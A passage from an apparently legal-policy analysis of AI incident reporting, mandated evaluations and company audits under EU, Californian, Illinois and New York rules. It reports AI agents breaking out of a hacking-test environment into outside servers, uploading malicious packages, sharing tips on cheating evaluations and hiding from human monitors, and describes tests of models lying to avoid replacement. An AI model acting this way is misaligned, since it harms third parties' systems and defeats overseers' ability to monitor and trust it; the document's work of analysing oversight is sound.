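The Code also refers to near misses, a term the Act doesn't use. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), near misses can require a provider to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and they inform its search for new risks. But the provider doesn't have to report a near miss as an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that in its guidance on reporting, the Commission similarly expects providers to keep track of information that might signal the lead-up to a serious incident, because such information is easily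 lost. The late-May observations at OpenAI are a good example. The Commission has also drafted guidance on the definition of a serious incident, but under Article 73, which covers high-risk systems.

### The incidents at RubyGems and a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble elsewhere. On May 12, RubyGems, a public library of software packages, stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knew who was behind it until September, when three independent researchers traced the files to OpenAI's agents. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) is most convinced by their evidence that the files these agents fetched and the tricks they used resembled those of agents OpenAI had already acknowledged.

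OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as harmless. It said it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI filed no incident report with the AI Office, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, though the article says the Act isn't clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

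The case for a report was weaker here than for Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 hadn't launched in May, so if only unreleased models took part, Küsters' argument would apply in full. Four days without new accounts is also a smaller harm than a breach of dozens of servers. But a provider can't report what it doesn't know about. According to Willison, either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after two similar incidents, or it found the attack and didn't tell RubyGems.

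The earlier agents had taken over a mostly abandoned German programming wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits over about two months, in which agents shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations and hiding from human monitors. Accounts of whether OpenAI reported this incident conflict. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that it hadn't, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who had confirmed the filing on the record eleven days earlier. His account is probably more reliable. Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's threshold, so OpenAI may have reported an incident it didn't have to report and left out a more damaging one.

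The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, after all three incidents. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

### California's "critical safety incident"

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that all three states define the term identically and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported.

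Two of those three categories cover death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in property damage. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but the incident didn't qualify because nobody was hurt.

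The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

There is a good reason for this exclusion. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would lie to avoid being replaced. Testers leave a fake memo about the replacement for the model to find, give the model a chance to copy itself, and then ask what it did. If the model lies, the test has revealed the behavior it was designed to detect. If the developer had to report every such lie to the state within 15 days, it would have a reason to run fewer of these tests, and officials would receive many reports about invented situations.

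OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but the exclusion may still not apply, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and ExploitGym was designed to test whether a model could hack the software it was given. OpenAI could argue that it had asked for advanced hacking along complex paths and that breaking out was an extreme form of that. This argument stretches the word "designed", since OpenAI had built the environment to keep the agents in. The exclusion also can't cover the behavior in May and June, some of which happened in training rather than in an evaluation.

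Deception is the harder element to prove. An agent that exploits a software flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, though one that poses as an authorized user arguably has. Küsters observes that concealment wasn't the main problem, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate. The required increase in catastrophic risk is easier to argue. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control.

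So the exclusion probably doesn't protect OpenAI, but the word "deceptive" might. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". That slightly overstates the case, but a company that chose not to report would have a respectable defense. If the fourth category did apply, there would also be a dispute about when the 15 days began, because they run from discovery and an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May.

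The public might not have learned much from a report in any case, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and the state publishes only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

### Anthropic's test incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses the disclosure alongside OpenAI's. By September 9 the number of incidents had reached four. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

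OpenAI's agents had to break out of their environment, whereas Anthropic's could already reach outside theirs and had wrong information about what was there. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

That last finding matters under SB 53 because the fourth category requires deception, and the others require death, injury or catastrophe. A model that openly breaks into four organizations therefore creates no duty to report, but one that deceives its developer might, even if it affects nothing outside the developer's own systems. This makes some sense if the fourth category exists to catch models that scheme against their developers, but less from the perspective of someone whose server was hacked.

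### Computer-crime law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which federally bans unauthorized access to computers, doesn't distinguish between a test and a product. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would commit a crime. Mishcon de Reya thinks most of what OpenAI's agents did would also have been a crime if a human had done it.

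But an AI agent can't be a defendant, and the act's access offenses require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI has said that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The choice of victim matters because OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test targets, though a prosecutor might argue that telling the agents to hack was enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The act doesn't require malice, but his view is unlikely to encourage a prosecution.

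The argument would be much stronger against a company that learned its agents were entering other people's systems and let the test continue. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw unauthorized internet access, which isn't the same as a break-in.

A civil suit for negligence seems more likely to succeed. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that further incidents would make it easier to argue that such breaches were foreseeable. A developer that runs a hacking test with weak containment in 2027 can't say, as OpenAI could in July, that nothing like this has happened before, at least on this scale.

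British law has a similar difficulty with intent. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offense. Data protection law, by contrast, doesn't depend on a human attacker. HSF Kramer concludes that a personal data breach caused by an agent is as reportable as any other. But the duty to notify the regulator falls first on the organization responsible for the data, which here would usually be the victim.

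### Reporting events that cause no harm

A law could instead list events that a developer must report whether or not harm results. American aviation rules, for example, require an airline to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure even if everyone lands safely. A list for AI might include a model that enters a computer system without its owner's permission, escapes a test environment or disables its monitoring. Under such a rule, nobody would need to decide whether OpenAI's agents were deceptive or how much damage Hugging Face suffered. If the list applied to every model above a compute threshold, the duty to report also wouldn't depend on whether the model had been released.

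*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) already uses a definition this broad, counting events that "did or could have caused harm". Küsters also looks to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones. Johnston wants legislatures to expand existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident whichever company it comes from.

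In California, this would take a new statute. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 doesn't change that, because a governor's order can direct state agencies but ordinarily can't rewrite a definition the legislature enacted.

*EU* (2025), from the software industry's trade association BSA, urged the Commission to limit reporting to serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or safety, and to align the rules with existing laws. One worry behind this position is that an agency that received every case of a model cheating on a test would soon stop reading them. Models cheat often, mostly in mundane ways such as finding the answers on a public website. Reports could also duplicate each other. Hugging Face, for example, had gone to the police before OpenAI knew it was involved. A detailed report could also describe a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed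 yet.

These are good reasons to keep the list short and the reports confidential at first, but weaker reasons to wait for harm. In its July 28 update, OpenAI counted four outside accounts that its models had entered as part of the Hugging Face incident, plus a few in other evaluations, which is few enough that an agency could read the reports in an afternoon.

The more serious objection is that a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for incidents. If the duty begins on discovery, a developer that searches its logs carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't, and will look worse. Legislators could reduce this incentive by also requiring developers to monitor their hacking tests and keep the logs. RubyGems might then have learned in May, rather than September, whose agents had filled it with malicious files.

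## Required evaluations and official inspections under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to look for dangers before anything goes wrong, as well as to report incidents afterwards. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to test those models itself. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) knew of no other jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models. The Act's rules apply only once a model falls within its scope, and it is disputed whether the Act covers models that a company keeps to itself.

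Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardized, up-to-date methods. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify who should run the tests, how long they should last or what result would be too dangerous. Paskov and colleagues pointed out that there were also no standards for the quality of these evaluations.

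Most of the detail now comes from the Code of Practice, particularly the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), other companies can show compliance by other means. But the AI Office would then have to argue from the Act's general wording that a particular test was necessary.

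### From the first checks to the Model Report

A signatory first writes a framework that describes in general terms how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before that model reaches the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

Under Measure 1.1, the framework must describe "trigger points", when the company will run quick and often automated tests. Measure 1.2 suggests defining them by time, training compute, development stage, who has access to the model or what tools it can use. For example, a company might test a model each time its training compute doubles, and again before giving it to its own engineers. The tests run "along the entire model lifecycle", so they start well before release. But the company chooses the triggers, and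 the quick tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards.

The company must also complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

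The analysis includes model evaluations. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are at least state of the art and some open-ended testing to find behavior that nobody thought to look for. Appendix 3 requires results that are accurate in the test, that predict behavior outside it and that others can reproduce, which are three of the four qualities Paskov and colleagues had proposed. Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, so testing the ordinary chatbot isn't enough if hackers could plausibly fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools.

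Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", which weakens this limit, but it must justify them to the AI Office.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because a low score can have several causes. They could show, for example, whether a model failed a biology test because it knew no biology or because the software crashed.

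The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The Code doesn't require the office to approve either version before customers get the model.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification no longer holds. The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. If the company deliberately changes a released model enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment before it supplies the changed version.

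### When a company must bring in outsiders

Article 55 lets a provider do all its own testing, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model too, as part of the full assessment. California, New York and Illinois have no comparable requirement.

The Code has two exceptions to the outside evaluation requirement. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model. For example, a developer can skip the outside evaluation for a smaller, cheaper version of its best model if the new version scores no higher on general and risk-specific benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different danger. The older model must normally have gone through a full assessment, but any model that reached the market before the Code's publication also qualifies, unless there is reason to think its risks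 unacceptable. This exception should rarely apply to a new flagship model, because companies seldom release one that scores no better than the last.

The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the failed search in its Model Report. A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office could ask to see the terms, but probably only after the model had launched.

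Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code doesn't forbid the company to pay them, and it doesn't say how much of their income can come from one developer. Presumably a nonprofit could get 5% of its income that way and still be independent, but not 90%. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report from a workshop the AI Office held on this subject. The Commission kept the workshop separate from its rules for experts it appoints itself.

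Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources. Under Appendix 3.4, access can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The three-week loan in the running example lasts only 15 business days. The 20-day figure isn't a strict minimum, but the developer would need a good explanation for the shorter period.

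After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exception also applies here. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Its promise not to retaliate covers the publication of findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

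The Code doesn't extend that promise to evaluators who test a model before release. The company may not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep the tests secret. It must include any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, and it must let them control publication of their findings as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. So if the evaluator in the running example found a serious problem, the AI Office would probably read about it at launch, but the evaluator's contract might prevent them from publishing it.

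### How much access is appropriate

The Code defines "appropriate" by reference to best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative" methods. This doesn't specify whether an evaluator should be able to fine-tune the model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the standard more concrete. They divide access into model access, information about the model and time to test it. The information covers training data, the setup in which people will use the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They propose three levels of access.

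At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model and its helpful-only version, read the chain of thought and switch off the input and output filters. They also get basic information, such as the model's standing instructions and the dangerous topics in its training data. Charnock and colleagues match this level to "best practice" and consider it suitable for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk.

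Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and a detailed description of the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues match this level to "the state of the art" and suggest it for models with significant jumps in capability. At Access Level 3, evaluators can also see and change the model's internal activity, and they receive full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. This goes beyond current practice, since Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting such white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

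More access to a model makes a test more rigorous because evaluators miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can estimate the chance of that answer directly. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short evaluation.

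The same access creates security risks. A competitor can use word probabilities to infer a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Most of the remedies Charnock and colleagues suggest, including expiring accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, are already common in other industries. Companies can also let evaluators run deeper tests through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues think that with such measures, Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

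Charnock and colleagues treat Level 1 as the least the Code allows for a frontier model, which may be too generous to developers. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, which would mean Level 2. Appendix 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and gives the example of fine-tuning, which evaluators can't do at Level 1. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that best practice won't always be enough and that the Code is open to interpretation. They are also inconsistent about time, because they say Level 1 evaluators have too little of it to design or repeat tests, yet give them 20 business days, which they elsewhere consider long enough for both.

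### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers don't depend on whether a company has signed the Code. Under Article 91, it can require providers to hand over the documents the Act makes them keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

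Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself on two grounds. It can check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground doesn't require the office to request documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access to the model, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

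The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and more if necessary. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the officials' activity, because the provider could otherwise learn which questions they ask and train the model to do well on them.

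The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, which is probably wise because many of the most experienced testers of frontier models gained that experience by working with developers. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

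In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Euractiv reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

The duties have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, but enforcement began a year later. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. The detailed rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

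The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. She didn't name the companies. At that point, the Commission had used only its power to request information, and Euractiv reported that it could still evaluate models.

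The AI Office's ability to run difficult evaluations will depend partly on its staff. The experts the European Commission appointed to lead drafting of the safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also urged the office to recruit the way the UK's institute does, with much higher pay than governments usually offer. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

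### What the public can read

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model Report | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, as far as confidentiality duties allow | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
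| Detailed records of evaluations | On request | Nothing under the Code |
| Results of the Commission's own evaluation | As the evaluation proceeds | Article 92 requires no publication |

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and it can remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

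California doesn't attach that condition to the summary that large developers must publish on deployment. The European public therefore has a weaker right to a summary, although European officials receive much more detail than Californian ones. This may matter little in practice, because a developer that launches in both places must publish its Californian report anyway, and Europeans can read it.

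### Why the release date still matters

Suppose the developer in the running example has signed the Code. The AI Office receives the developer's framework early, possibly while the model is still in training. But the Model Report isn't due until release, so the office may first see the outside evaluator's findings almost three months after the loan began. If the developer kept training the model in the meantime, it must redo any part of the assessment that is no longer appropriate. But the developer decides which parts those are, and the office can review that decision only later.

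The office could try to act sooner. Article 92 doesn't limit evaluations to released models, and the power to keep a model off the market suggests that the Commission expects to intervene before some launches. That power is only weak evidence, because the Commission could also use it to stop further sales of a model already on the market. A provider could also argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose model.

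If the developer cancels the release and keeps using the model internally, the office may never receive a Model Report on it, the gap Kwon and Casper identified. The outside evaluation may also never happen, because the Code requires it as part of the full assessment, whose only fixed deadline is market placement. The quick tests at trigger points would continue, but nobody outside the company would have to take part.

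This gap is hard to reconcile with the broad reading of Recital 97 that Kwon and Casper share with Pistillo. The Code uses the Act's definitions, so if internal use counts as market placement, the Model Report and the outside evaluation should both be due before internal use begins. The gap exists only if a court rejects that reading, or if companies and the AI Office don't apply it in practice.

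Even without a separate report on internal models, officials can learn something about them from the reports on released ones. Under Measure 7.1, a company must describe how it uses a released model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. If an official read that a much stronger coding model was coming, they could request more information. But the descriptions can be brief, and a company that sells nothing in Europe wouldn't have to write them.

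The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a company over a long period with access similar to an employee's. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The workshop's questions include whether these evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, and on what grounds the company could delay or redact their findings.

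## Audits that attach to the company

Illinois has partly solved the problem of models that never reach customers by placing a duty on the developer. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, even if it releases nothing that year. California and New York have no such requirement, although an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to take part in compliance audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*.

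### Who needs an audit

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first meets this definition after the law takes effect gets 90 days before its duty begins. A covered company still needs an audit even if it lends a model to an evaluator, uses the model internally for a while and then deletes it.

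The revenue threshold still makes the audit requirement depend on sales. A company that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt, however powerful its internal model. This gap matters little while the leading developers all sell products, but it would matter if a well-funded newcomer planned to keep its models for internal use.

### What the auditor checks

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Besides the developer's framework, that section covers transparency reports, summaries of internal risk sent to the state, misleading statements and redactions. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor could leave it out, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance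 with the whole Act. The drafters may not have intended this gap, because the Act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law also requires audits of incident reporting.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend any improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety commitments. The Act doesn't define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins suggest they could include board oversight of catastrophic risk and a written procedure for reporting safety problems to senior managers. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

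The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, which differs from a model evaluation. An evaluator might ask a model for help with a biological weapon and record the answer. The auditor checks whether the developer ran that test when it had committed to in its framework, and what it did about the result. Headlines can obscure this difference. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the requirement "safety audits of frontier AI models".

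The Act neither requires nor forbids the auditor to test models. A developer could invite the auditor to run tests, and lending a model mainly for that purpose wouldn't count as deployment in Illinois, but the auditor probably couldn't insist on testing. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and an auditor might argue that this includes the model if there is no other way to check a claim, for example that a filter blocks certain questions. However, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of documents. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews either, though without them it would be hard to judge whether a safety chief has real authority.

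### Who can read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report may not appear until 2029.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The statute's text supports this, since officials can ask for access to the report but the developer may give them the redacted version. Another provision exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public records requests, but it doesn't give officials the power to demand them. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to have an unredacted report sometimes, which the developer might volunteer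 or the Attorney General might obtain in a lawsuit.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a safety test, and the developer redacts the finding as a trade secret. The redaction would probably be unlawful, since a skipped test is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. But the Attorney General would see only a blacked-out paragraph and a short justification, and might have no reason to suspect a problem.

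The next year's auditor could catch improper redactions in an audit report. The developer must give its auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act, including the previous audit report, and the auditor checks compliance with the limits on redaction, among other rules. The auditor, a private firm chosen by the developer, therefore has a clearer right to read the full report than the officials who enforce the law.

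The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to redact heavily.

### Registration in New York

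New York's registration duty also hardly depends on whether a developer has deployed its model, because the RAISE Act, as DLA Piper quotes it, covers any frontier model that a company develops or deploys at least partly in New York, or that is "operating" there. A model being tested is usually still in development, and one that employees use is operating.

The location of the people and servers matters more. If the evaluator in the running example works in Brooklyn and sends questions to a model on a server in Oregon, the model arguably operates partly in New York. If the evaluator, the servers and the developer's staff are all in California and the developer cancels the release, New York probably has no claim.

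Registration is also much less intrusive than an audit. Cooley describes New York's version as a disclosure of responsible contacts, plus payments toward the scheme's running costs. In Illinois, the developer must register its business names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and the state can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing.

### Licensed auditors

In Illinois, the developer can choose any auditor that fits the statute's description, and the state doesn't have to approve the choice. Several proposals would instead use independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, expert body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets particular safety criteria.

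The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license most of these organizations. Large developers would hire them for audits twice a year. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to take on the work, but people harmed after a careless audit couldn't sue the auditor. A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks, which is harder than checking whether a company kept its own promises.

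The federal draft would override some state laws. Even without an override, Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if that law had equivalent audits and met the Illinois Act's other conditions.

California started with the auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets organizations apply for IVO status, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 doesn't require any developer to use an IVO. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, under both laws, a covered audit examines the internal controls, systems or processes that a company needs to obey state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits.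 OpenAI supported the laws, while the trade association BSA objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled.

SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management while officials check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says this approach will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment in California. A new bill there, the ASSURE Act, would add third-party auditors. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. If the rules expressly covered development, there would be less reason to argue about whether a test counted as deployment.

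Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, rather than to a whole company, and to lapse when the version or the use changes. A model may need an IVO's attention when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because danger can also come from weak security, poor management or a model that nobody outside the company uses.

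These positions can be reconciled. A law can require a company to have an audit even if it cancels a release, and also require each finding about a model to name the version tested. Illinois places the audit duty on the company. An audit report under its law could truthfully conclude that a developer followed its framework all year, but a hospital shouldn't read that as evidence that the developer's latest model gives safe medical advice.

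### How much confidence an audit can give

"Audit" can mean three weeks of questioning a model or years of access to a company's servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind they are getting. The proposal's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
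| 1: limited | Tests one system over weeks or a few months and reads selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Spends months repeating some internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
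| 3: high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Verifies hardware and records continuously, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

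Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, though they thought the fourth might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The Illinois audit doesn't exactly match any of these levels. An auditor who compares decision records with the framework is doing part of a second-level audit. But even a first-level audit includes testing a model, which Illinois doesn't require. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to state a level of confidence, although the description of methods should help a careful reader estimate how reliable the conclusion is.

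### Objections to company audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators often know the people who work for developers and think like them, so hiring more people from the same circle wouldn't provide much fresh scrutiny.

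Firms can partly solve this by working together. An accounting firm could lead the audit and hire specialists in biology or cybersecurity, which the Illinois wording allows. Many of those specialists own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Illinois bans a financial interest between the developer and the "third party". That term probably means the audit firm, so it is less clear whether individual team members could own shares in the developer. The report must at least disclose their conflicts of interest.

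A more familiar problem is that the audited company pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says AI evaluators have told her they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. Illinois bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the findings, but a developer can still hire a friendlier firm the following year.

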